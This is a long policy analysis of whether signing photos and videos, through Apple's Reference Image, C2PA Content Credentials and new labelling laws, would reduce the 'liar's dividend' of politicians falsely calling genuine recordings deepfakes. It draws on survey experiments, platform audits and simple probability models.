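Apple describes the iPhone as the world's most popular camera, so its choice of authentication method matters a great deal. On 9 September 2026 Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max with a feature called Reference Image, which does not rely on Content Credentials. Six days later Apple's security engineers published an account of the design. Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS and whom Apple briefed before the launch, adds some details in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026), an article for Tech Policy Press. Reference Image works in six steps.

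1. In the factory, each camera sensor generates its own pair of keys. The private key never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies the public one.
2. The photographer chooses Reference mode. The sensor restarts in a restricted state in which its own software can't change the pixels.
3. The sensor signs the raw pixel data immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system receives them. A security chip elsewhere in the phone signs details that the sensor doesn't have, such as the zoom setting.
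4. The phone adds time stamps and stores the signed bundle, which Apple calls a secure digital negative.
5. If the photographer wants proof, she tells the phone to "develop" the negative. The phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even the company can't see the data. The servers check that the signature is valid and that the sensor belongs to that phone. They then do the minimum processing needed to produce a viewable picture, and sign it with an Apple signature that is the same for every reference image.
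6. The phone shows the reference image beside the photographer's ordinary photo, which she remains free to edit. Anyone who compares them can see what she changed.

The cloud step is necessary because software has to turn the raw sensor data into a picture by reconstructing the colours and correcting for the lens. If the phone did this before signing, someone who had taken control of its software could alter the picture first. Signing the raw data and processing it on servers outside the phone prevents this.

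The time stamps don't rely on the phone's own clock either. About every 15 minutes on average, the phone requests a signed token from Apple's time service and keeps the latest one. After taking a picture, it requests another. If the tokens are from 14:00 and 14:09, the photographer must have taken the picture between those times. The method also works offline, but less precisely. If a phone lost its connection at 14:00 and regained it at 21:00, the tokens would show only that the picture dates from those seven hours. That might not settle a dispute about a protest during which the authorities had shut down the mobile network.

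Apple's engineers (Apple, 2026) give several reasons for not relying on C2PA's approach. They argue that existing systems sign a picture only after software has processed it, so a compromised phone could sign a fake. These systems then depend on every program in the editing chain, and a viewer can't tell if one has failed. They also rely on the phone's operating system for the time, and they can tie a picture to a particular device or person, which is dangerous for photographers working under hostile governments.

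Apple sells a rival to C2PA, but its first objection has some support from within C2PA, since Young and colleagues at Microsoft also want secure hardware in capture devices. They would improve C2PA by having signing certificates state how secure the device is, as newer versions of the standard allow, and by having platforms find ways to distinguish secure records from insecure ones. The privacy objection is weaker. A manufacturer could implement C2PA in a way that exposes photographers, but the standard permits pseudonymous certificates and lets people redact sensitive fields.

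Apple's design has its own problems. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) quotes developers who asked what would happen if someone photographed a screen, and who pointed out that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple runs an AI model that scores raw data on whether they have the physical characteristics of its sensors, and it can revoke every image from a sensor whose pictures deviate too far from those characteristics. It keeps the model's workings private, which Gregory thinks is defensible because publishing them would help forgers. He notes that Apple doesn't say whether the model looks for photographed screens, which specialist capture apps have guarded against for some time.

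The more serious limitation for countering the liar's dividend is that the photographer has to opt in. Someone who sees a bag fall from a White House window will probably not switch to Reference mode before filming, and the mode would not have signed the video anyway, because Apple offers it only for photos. It is available only on phones that cost at least $1,199. At launch it was unavailable in China, and people in the European Union could view and develop reference images but not capture them. Reference Image will probably be most useful to photojournalists and others who expect their photos to be disputed.

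### Buying into two schemes

A journalist who checks Content Credentials can't automatically validate a picture signed under a scheme that only Apple's products can read, and a journalist who relies on Apple's scheme can't automatically validate Content Credentials. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* raised this problem before the launch. Apple has since given other developers a way to display reference images in their apps, but only on its own operating systems. A newspaper that edits on Windows computers would need another method.

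The model in the second section shows how the split could stall adoption. If 12% of users sign their pictures with one scheme, the benefit to each is ln(1 + 19.1 × 0.12), or 1.19, which exceeds the cost of 1, and others join in. If half of them use each scheme and neither group can check the other's pictures, each user benefits from only the 6% on the same scheme. The benefit falls to 0.76 and adoption stalls, though just as many people are signing. AT&T's incompatible telephones had the same effect on a smaller scale in the 1990s.

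A state that chose Apple's scheme would get strong proof that a sensor captured a scene, which suits police photographs and inspectors' records. But it would depend on one company for the phones, the servers that develop the pictures and the decision to revoke them. European public bodies could not have used it at launch. C2PA suits a press office better, because editors crop and caption pictures and the record has to include those changes. C2PA would also let the state choose between many suppliers, though products vary in how securely they sign.

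The split matters less if everyone who checks pictures can verify both kinds of signature. A government could require any verification tool it buys to read both, and could offer the public a free version. Governments have more influence over the makers of such tools than over Apple. The two schemes would remain separate, but a court or newspaper could accept whichever signature a witness's phone produced. This would also be cheaper than replacing thousands of officials' phones with another brand. Apple would have to make verification possible outside its own systems, which a large government customer could reasonably ask for.

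### What platforms do with credentials

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that files often lose valid credentials before they reach viewers. In October 2025, reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora generator, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms with the default settings. Every platform removed the credential, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

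Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, has run two larger audits, which measured whether platforms labelled AI content.

| Test | Files posted | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One AI video | 8 | None kept the credential; one disclosed that the clip was synthetic |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts of AI images and videos | 5 | 169 posts (33%) labelled |
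| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos | The same 5 | 67% labelled on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about half on YouTube, a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |

Every platform except Instagram did better in the second audit than in the first. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 synthetic images in March, although Meta, its owner, sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta's image generator did not seem to attach Content Credentials.

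Some of the failures came from companies reading different metadata fields. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets standards for news metadata, compared the results (IPTC 2026). Meta's generator labels a picture as AI-made in an older metadata field. OpenAI and Google put the label in a C2PA manifest, but use different versions of the standard. Instagram seemed to read only the older field and LinkedIn only the manifest. Pinterest read both, but could interpret OpenAI's manifests and not Google's. A government that asked only for cameras "supporting C2PA" could run into the same incompatibility.

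All three tests used AI-made files, but the liar's dividend concerns genuine ones. A platform can read a credential to decide whether to add an "AI" label, then discard the credential. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. A rising share of labelled AI content therefore doesn't mean that platforms will keep the credential on a witness's signed photograph. The Post's result is more relevant, because a platform that strips metadata from an AI video probably strips it from a real one too, though none of the testers checked.

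In *C2PA Investigations* (2025), the software developer Tim Bray describes how hard it was to find any photo online that still had its credentials after ordinary commercial processing. He also thinks stripping metadata is arguably a good default on social media, because it protects people's privacy. A platform that wanted to keep credentials would have to separate them from details that users didn't mean to publish.

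Social platforms also have less reason to act than the browsers and mailbox providers that spread earlier standards, since Instagram loses little if viewers wrongly doubt a genuine video. TikTok did join C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). Instagram's latest change, which Hutchinson (2026) reported on 2 December in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, puts more of the burden on creators to label their own AI images and videos. Honest creators may comply, but others can leave the label off, so viewers can't tell from a missing label whether a recording is genuine.

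### Laws on marking AI output

Lawmakers have begun to require what the companies promised to do voluntarily. *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026) summarises the main rules and is the source for most of the dates and penalties below. Eddan Katz, who runs policy for Encypher, a company that sells provenance technology, wrote it 11 days after two of the rules took effect.

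| Law | Who must comply | What they must do | From | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI | Mark synthetic output in a form that machines can read | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People and organisations using AI systems | Label deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest, with some exceptions | 2 August 2026 | The same |
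| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers with more than a million monthly users | Embed disclosures that are hard to remove; offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, counted again each day |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect and show standards-compliant provenance data; don't strip them | 1 January 2027 | The same |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of phones, cameras and voice recorders | Create provenance records by default; may let users turn this off | 1 January 2028 | The same |
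| China's labelling measures | AI services and online platforms | Label AI output, both visibly and in metadata | 1 September 2025 | Set by other Chinese laws |

Some European deadlines may be later than those in the table, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving AI systems already on the market extra time to meet the marking duty. A voluntary code of practice adds technical detail to Article 50. Under its first draft, from December 2025, AI providers would combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single method is reliable enough. Neither the EU nor California requires C2PA by name, but Katz expects many companies to use it.

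A firm with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a European fine of €300 million. In California, a single violation that lasted a whole year would cost about $1.8 million, which a large platform could easily afford. But if a court treated each picture stripped of its provenance data as a separate violation, the total would be enormous.

The European and Chinese rules, and the first part of California's, concern only AI output. They should reduce deception if platforms show the marks to viewers. They affect the liar's dividend indirectly, because if nearly all AI videos carried a detectable mark, the lack of one would be evidence that a video is real. Suppose a viewer thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or AI-made, and 80% of AI clips still carry a detectable mark when viewers see them. Finding no mark would reduce the probability that the clip is AI-made from 50% to about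 17%. If only 30% still carried one, the probability would fall only to about 41%.

The lower figure is probably more accurate for political fakes. A forger can choose a tool that adds no mark, and Katz reports that Midjourney, a popular image generator, still embedded no manifest. Farid found no AI watermarks in the White House window video, but Trump's supporters could reasonably have replied that many fakes carry no watermark.

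### Laws on genuine recordings

Of the three laws, only California's also protects the provenance of genuine recordings. From January 2027, large platforms may not strip a standards-compliant provenance record from a file, whether the file came from an AI generator or a camera. From January 2028, phones must create such a record unless the owner turns the feature off. These rules cover both signing and checking, whether or not either is profitable. Utah and Washington have passed laws aligned with California's, but the United States still has no general federal law. China's rules do not apply to hardware makers.

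The platform rule should have effects well beyond California. When someone in Ohio uploads a picture, the platform doesn't know who will view it, so the simplest way to comply is to keep every credential. The phone rule may not spread the same way, because a manufacturer could make signing the default only on phones sold in California, much as Apple already turns Reference Image on and off by region. Katz argues that companies will apply the stricter rule everywhere because running separate systems is inconvenient. But his argument is mainly about AI services, and his employer would benefit if he is right.

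The wording leaves room for minimal compliance. The Post reported that platforms must make provenance information "conspicuously available", but a company could argue that a small icon leading to a menu is conspicuous enough. The duty also applies only to data that comply with a standard. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of C2PA, points out that C2PA is an industry effort, not a government or international standard. California's regulators will probably accept it anyway, because there is no comparable alternative. It is less clear whether platforms would also have to preserve Apple's reference images.

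Reference Image as launched would probably not satisfy the 2028 rule, because owners have to turn it on and the rule requires records by default. Apple has about a year to adopt C2PA, turn its own mode on for everyone or persuade regulators that something else qualifies. Its decision will affect content authentication more than any government order for phones, since a default setting on the iPhone would reach millions of people who have never heard of provenance.

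A law on new phones could spread signing much further than government purchasing. If every phone sold from January 2028 signed by default, and people replaced their phones every three years, a third of phones would be signing after a year. The share would pass the 9% tipping point from the earlier example in just over three months and the 53% one after about 19 months. On the earlier estimate, if the government bought signing phones for every employee who has an official phone, the share would never rise much above 2%. The law's advantage would shrink if manufacturers confined the default to California, which has about 12% of the American population, or if many owners switched it off.

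### What purchasing can still add

For phones and social platforms, purchasing can add very little to a law like California's. It is more useful for products the laws leave out, the most important of which is editing software. As Katz describes them, the laws bind companies that offer generative AI, large platforms, and makers of capture devices. A plain program for cropping and captioning could delete the provenance record without breaking these rules. If a news agency edited a signed photograph in such a program, the photograph would reach the platform without a record to preserve. Governments probably buy a larger share of editing software than of phones, so an order could make a difference there.

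Government buyers can also demand better signatures than the law requires. Phone makers could do the minimum to comply with California's law, as many domain owners did with DMARC, and keep their signing keys in ordinary software. A government contract could specify a conformance level, hardware protection for the key and a plan for replacing certificates quickly after a fault like Nikon's. Suppliers might then sell the stronger version to everyone, though a phone maker with few government customers might not bother making it.

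Agencies could also use purchasing to find out which products lose credentials, by placing orders in 2027, a year before the capture rule takes effect. They could pay for regular audits like Indicator's, using genuine photographs as well as AI images. Claire Wardle, a communications scholar at Cornell, urged researchers and regulators to repeat such tests in response to the first audit, because a company's announcement of a feature doesn't prove that the feature works. An audit costs far less than a fleet of phones, and California's attorney general could use the results to enforce the platform rule.

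Courts don't need platforms to display credentials, because lawyers can submit the original file. A committee that advises on the US rules of evidence has drafted a working rule, 901(c), for disputes about AI fabrication. Anyone claiming that a recording is a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. Only then would the other side have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. A valid provenance record would help it do so. If the committee adopts the rule, a defendant could no longer rely on a bare denial. Governments could prepare by buying body cameras that sign their recordings and evidence systems that keep the signatures. They would also need to pay for tools and training so that defence lawyers can check the records.

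## Would widespread authentication reduce the liar's dividend?

Widespread authentication would reduce the liar's dividend only if false denials persuade ordinary viewers today and proof about a recording would change their minds. A court can ask an expert to check a recording's credential before deciding whom to believe, but voters seldom look that closely, and some want a denial to be true.

### How much a false denial gains

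Schiff and colleagues ran five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In two experiments some participants watched a video of the remark and the rest read a transcript, while in the other three everyone read about it. Most participants then saw a statement the researchers had written for the politician. One version dismissed the story as misinformation and stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days. Another dismissed it and blamed his opponents. In four experiments, the control group saw no response from him. Participants then said how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to him.

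Both false claims raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal. Talking about uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and blaming opponents by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists consider 0.2 a medium effect. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim. Blaming opponents worked best on members of the politician's own party, but it also won over some members of the other party.

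Three of the four tests in which people watched the video showed no clear gain. In the fourth, in November 2022, politicians who blamed their opponents gained 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021. The researchers' own summary for Brookings, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, suggests that such claims may become more effective as awareness grows. But the midterm elections had also just taken place and may have made people readier to rally behind their party.

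AI video became convincing only after these experiments ended. In the main newer experiment, run in early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring words in a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip online with a claim that the politician was drunk. Some participants then read a statement calling the clip a deepfake, and the others read an apology. The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiments.

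| Experiment | Participants | Scandal shown as | False claim compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence | Text: support up 0.15–0.19 standard deviations. Video: no clear change |
| Schiff and colleagues, spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence | Talking about uncertainty: support up 0.08, barely distinguishable from chance |
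| Schiff and colleagues, October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Apology | Support up 0.10 |
| Schiff and colleagues, November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence | Text: support up 0.21–0.24. Video: up 0.14, only when he blamed opponents |
| Schiff and colleagues, November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence | Belief in the scandal down from 44% to 35–36% |
| Grohmann and colleagues, early 2024 | 182 | Video | Apology | Rating of leadership up 1.2 points on a seven-point scale |

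The German result looks dramatic mainly because it compares lying with apologising. Someone who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted it, so a politician who denies it is bound to look more capable. The experiment can't show that lying works better than saying nothing. The participants also knew little about either politician and had no party loyalty to protect. On the other hand, Grohmann and colleagues point out that about half of the videos in the American experiments were already somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to deny than a scandal that has just broken.

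The researchers' most worrying finding is that viewers who read an apology from Dade Phelan, then speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, remained unsure whether the footage was genuine, even though he had apparently admitted what it showed. Asked whether the video had been technically manipulated, on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes) with 4 meaning undecided, they gave an average answer of 4.1. Those who had read his supposed claim that the video was a deepfake averaged 5.2.

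Outside the laboratory, a false denial can also fail. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, claimed in July 2023 that AI had produced a recording of his voice, which investigators showed was authentic. His denial seems to have fooled fewer people than an actual deepfake the study also examined, and one commenter told him he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake.

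Schiff and colleagues found no difference in trust in the news media between people who saw a single false denial and people who saw no response. Trust was lower after a false denial than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. But only 23% to 33% of people in the control groups trusted the media to begin with, and nobody in these experiments heard the same politician call stories fake week after week.

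False denials worked best against written reports, which is a problem for authentication. If a newspaper describes a politician's remark and has no recording, there is nothing for a camera to sign, and a signature on the article would prove only that the newspaper published it. In the October 2021 experiment, blaming misinformation also worked only 0.06 standard deviations better than a plain denial, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So some of the measured dividend probably has little to do with AI, and signed media wouldn't remove it.

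### Would proof change people's minds?

A credential can weaken a denial if people support the politician because they think the file is fake, but the evidence that they think so is mixed. In three of the American experiments, support rose but belief in the scandal didn't clearly fall. Belief fell only in the last American experiment, where Schiff and colleagues asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words. In the German experiment, the false claim made people more suspicious of the video, but this suspicion explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings.

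*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja and colleagues, suggests that most voters who see false political content already agree with it, so a politician's denial may give supporters permission to disbelieve genuine evidence. A small authentication icon on a video won't dissuade a supporter who is looking for an excuse to reject it.

A test of fact-checking is more encouraging. In the spring 2021 experiment, some participants read the politician's false claim followed by a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation. The statement said there was evidence that he "did make the comments as originally reported", according to the *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*. The politician's gain of 0.08 standard deviations disappeared. That gain was barely detectable even without the fact-check, though, and the politicians, who no longer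 held office, did not reply to the fact-check as they would in a campaign. Fewer than 2% of participants clicked on further advice about spotting fake news, so few of them would probably have opened a picture's history either.

The fact-check also confirmed that the politician had made the remarks, which a credential can't do. Credentials might therefore do more good when reporters and fact-checkers use them than when voters see them. A reporter could use a valid credential to answer a denial within minutes, whereas Farid had to study shadows and flags to assess the White House window video.

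No published experiment seems to have shown people a genuine scandal video with a Content Credential and then the politician's denial. The nearest studies concern labels on AI-made material. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 simulated social media posts, divided equally between real photographs and AI images and between true and false captions. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and another saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

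| Image | Caption | What changed when some posts had AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | Slightly more people rejected the caption (85% with a label, 82% without) |
| AI-made | True | Fewer people believed the caption |
| Real photograph | False | More people believed the caption |
| Real photograph | True | No clear change |

People treated the label as a judgment of whether the caption was true, although it described only how the image was made. They did so even when a third of the labels were wrong. Overall, labels made them slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Similarly, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a representative sample of British adults considered a text less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated, but the labels had few wider effects.

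The last row of the table matters most for the liar's dividend. Labels on AI images did not make people more willing to believe true claims with genuine photographs. This is some reason to doubt that laws on marking AI output will indirectly help honest witnesses. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest certifying authentic material as well, because their participants were more inclined to reject true claims than to accept false ones. The researchers cite an analysis of 67 papers that found the same tendency.

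But a "captured with a camera" label could mislead people in the opposite direction. If viewers take it to mean that the caption is true, it would make an old photograph of a riot more convincing when somebody reposts it as today's news. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with indicators resembling Content Credentials, in which people confused the credibility of the indicator with that of the picture. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a newer user study of credit lines on pictures of conflicts, doesn't settle the matter because it used only images that people had made or altered with AI.

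### An official speech, a press photograph and a phone video

Suppose a ministry films a minister's speech, signs the video and publishes it. The signature protects him against impersonation and also helps against misleading cuts. During India's 2024 election campaign, somebody edited a genuine speech by a senior minister to reverse its meaning, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A signed copy of the full speech would give fact-checkers a reliable version to compare with such a clip.

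The minister can hardly call the speech a deepfake after his own staff have signed it, but he is more likely to want to deny a remark that a guest recorded at a private dinner. The ministry's signature doesn't apply to that recording. The signatures could even give him a new excuse, because he could say that all his genuine statements carry the ministry's credential and this one doesn't. The argument is bad, since the ministry only promised to sign its own publications, but participants in the label experiment misread labels in much the same way.

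Next, suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of the minister accepting an envelope, and the camera digitally signs the picture. The minister can no longer plausibly say that AI generated the picture or that an editor added the envelope. He can still say that the photographer staged the scene or photographed a screen, or that the envelope held something innocent. Some cameras record depth, which can help rule out a photographed screen, but they can't record what is in the envelope.

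Still, these excuses are weaker than "it's AI" because they are specific enough for others to check. The minister would have to accuse a particular newspaper of staging a scene, and the newspaper could produce the photographer, the frames taken before and after, and other people who were in the room.

The minister could also attack the signature. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security review by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, found that approved checking tools sometimes gave opposite results for the same image. Some accepted signatures whose certificates the issuer had cancelled. A picture from a pilot by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, even though the file had not changed. The reviewers advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence, although one of them works at the NSA, which recommends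 Content Credentials.

Contradictory signals would also help a denier. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that one image can carry both a valid credential that mentions no AI and a watermark that marks it as AI-made. Viewers won't know which to believe. If they learn that this can happen, a politician could cite the possibility to cast doubt on pictures whose signals don't conflict.

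Defenders of the standard can reply that its engineers can fix these faults. Nemecek and colleagues classified all 3,500 test images correctly by checking credentials and watermarks together, though they had created the images and added the watermarks themselves. Golaszewski and colleagues propose repairs for the faults they found, and they report that version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of these repairs. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Until the tools reliably give the same result, a newspaper should also keep the original file and the photographer's notes.

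Finally, suppose a passer-by films a police officer beating a man in handcuffs and posts the clip anonymously. If the phone didn't sign the clip, or the platform removed the credential, the police chief can call it AI-made and ask why nobody will put their name to it. If the credential survives, it shows that a phone of a certain model recorded the clip and that nobody has altered it since. The chief would then need another excuse, such as that the clip leaves out an earlier attack on the officer. Authentication would do most to counter the liar's dividend in this case, but this is also where a credential is least likely to reach the viewer.

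War crimes trials face the same problem. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives hypothetical examples from the International Criminal Court, including a commander who says his voice was cloned and a state that says footage of mistreated detainees is fabricated. Such a claim can be useful even if it never persuades the judges, because prosecutors may have to call experts and look for whoever filmed the footage, and a frightened witness may refuse to come forward. A credential on the original file would answer the claim sooner, but investigators often find only a copy on social media.

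### The cost to unsigned footage

Unsigned footage would become easier to deny if most genuine recordings had a credential. In their textbook, Darapaneni and colleagues use assumed numbers to calculate how much easier.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 political recordings, 300 are fakes. Viewers use a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If nobody signs anything, 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass the detector, so a recording that passes has a 96% chance of being genuine. If 90% of the genuine recordings carry a credential that forgers can't copy, only 70 genuine recordings are unsigned. About 67 of those pass the detector, along with the same 30 fakes, so an unsigned recording that passes has only a 69% chance of being genuine.

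The general formula is

P = (1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)].

P is the probability that an unsigned recording that passes the detector is genuine, p is the share of recordings that are fake, and c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a credential. The detector catches a share s of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine recordings. The liar's dividend in this model is 1 − P, the doubt that a guilty person can exploit. The table applies the formula to a good detector and a weaker one.

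| Genuine recordings with a credential | P if the detector catches 90% of fakes | P if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 88% |
| 50% | 92% | 79% |
| 90% | 69% | 42% |

If the detector is good, credentials don't make the average genuine recording much more believable. When 90% of genuine recordings are signed, those are certain to be genuine and the unsigned ones have a 69% chance, for an average of 97%, compared with 96% without credentials. Credentials mainly shift credibility from people who don't sign to people who do. With the weaker detector, the average rises more, from 88% to 94%. According to the textbook, detectors can be expected to keep falling behind the tools that make fakes, so the results for the weaker detector may be the better guide to the future.

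The textbook treats the penalty as how provenance is supposed to work. Unsigned recordings lose credibility, so everyone who wants to be believed learns to sign, until "the only unsigned recordings are the ones nobody vouches for." This is a fair answer for political campaigns and newspapers, which can buy the right cameras. It doesn't help a witness who has an old phone or is afraid to leave signing on. Default signing on new phones would leave fewer such witnesses, but each would face more suspicion.

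Defenders have two better replies. The first is that sensible viewers will account for how often credentials get lost. If 90% of genuine recordings carried a credential but platforms stripped it from 80% of those, an unsigned recording would have a 95% chance of being genuine with the good detector. So while platforms keep removing credentials, both the penalty for unsigned recordings and the benefit of credentials would be small.

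The other reply is that people can judge a recording by more than its signature. If a second clip turned up from another angle, and such a clip were ten times likelier to exist if the beating happened than if it didn't, the probability would rise from 69% back to 96%. Journalists who investigate footage from wars and protests already check it against buildings, weather and other people's videos. These methods also work on unsigned footage, so a government that wants people to believe true recordings has reason to pay for such investigations as well as for cameras that sign their recordings.

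### Risks to the person filming

Signing doesn't have to reveal a name, and both C2PA and Apple give people ways to stay anonymous. But someone who starts filming the police in a hurry won't check the settings first, and a precise time and place can narrow down who was filming to a few people.

Protecting privacy can also weaken the proof. Golaszewski and colleagues found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro left a photo's location outside the part of the file that the signature protects. The location can therefore be removed later, but a valid signature doesn't authenticate it. Because of privacy concerns, the standard also makes it optional to check whether a certificate has been cancelled. A forger with a stolen key may benefit if the viewer's tool skips the check.

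The reviewers argue that much of this conflict is avoidable. Extra signatures could protect the location while letting people remove it. Checking tools could also use published lists of cancelled certificates, which the reviewers consider much better for privacy than the online lookup the standard allows. Governments could require both methods in their purchasing, but C2PA would first have to permit the lists, which its standard currently forbids.

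A witness who fears being identified could send the signed original to a newspaper or a human rights group, which would check it, remove the identifying details and publish the copy under its own signature. The public would then have to trust the publisher, and people who dismiss most news organisations may not. This approach would probably work better in court, where a judge could examine the original in private.

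### When the state is the signer

People trust a signature only as much as they trust the signer. The White House's altered photograph of Levy Armstrong showed that a government can publish realistic images that mislead. That same month, according to a news story cited in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), the official White House account posted a Pixar-style AI meme targeting Somalis. The meme was obviously a cartoon, but people who saw both posts might reasonably wonder how much to trust a White House signature.

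People abroad would doubt the signer more. When Venezuela's communications minister said that footage of the American strike on a boat was probably AI-made, he already knew that it came from the US government, so a White House credential would have added nothing. A signature from the camera on the aircraft would have been more relevant, but he could have replied that the Americans control the camera too.

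A government can also make the false denial itself, and it may have the power to suppress the evidence. Indian rules that took effect in February 2026 give platforms three hours to respond to government or court orders about unlawful content, down from 36, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. An official who falsely called a genuine clip a deepfake might be able to have it removed before anyone had examined it. A credential would help the person who posted the clip to appeal, but the public might have lost interest by then.

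Defenders can fairly say that signing makes a government more accountable. An agency that has signed a doctored picture can't later blame a hacker or a parody account. Signed originals would also make tampering easier to prove. People were able to compare the two versions of Levy Armstrong's picture only because another official's account had already posted the original. If agencies signed photographs when they took them and kept the originals in a public archive, reporters could compare versions without needing an official to have posted the original.

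Citizens who distrust the government could still check a signature from a phone maker or a newspaper, as long as the state lets independent authorities issue the certificates. Agencies should also buy the same commercial products as everyone else, because a special government scheme would raise the suspicions that helped defeat the Clipper chip.

Body cameras are the main case where a state's signature helps against denial, because the police own the cameras and are also the people likely to deny the footage. A police chief would struggle to disown a signed clip of an officer beating a handcuffed man, but he could still withhold it, and an officer could switch the camera off. For the signature to help the man, the city would have to send the signed files to an archive that the police can't edit, and let his lawyer see them.
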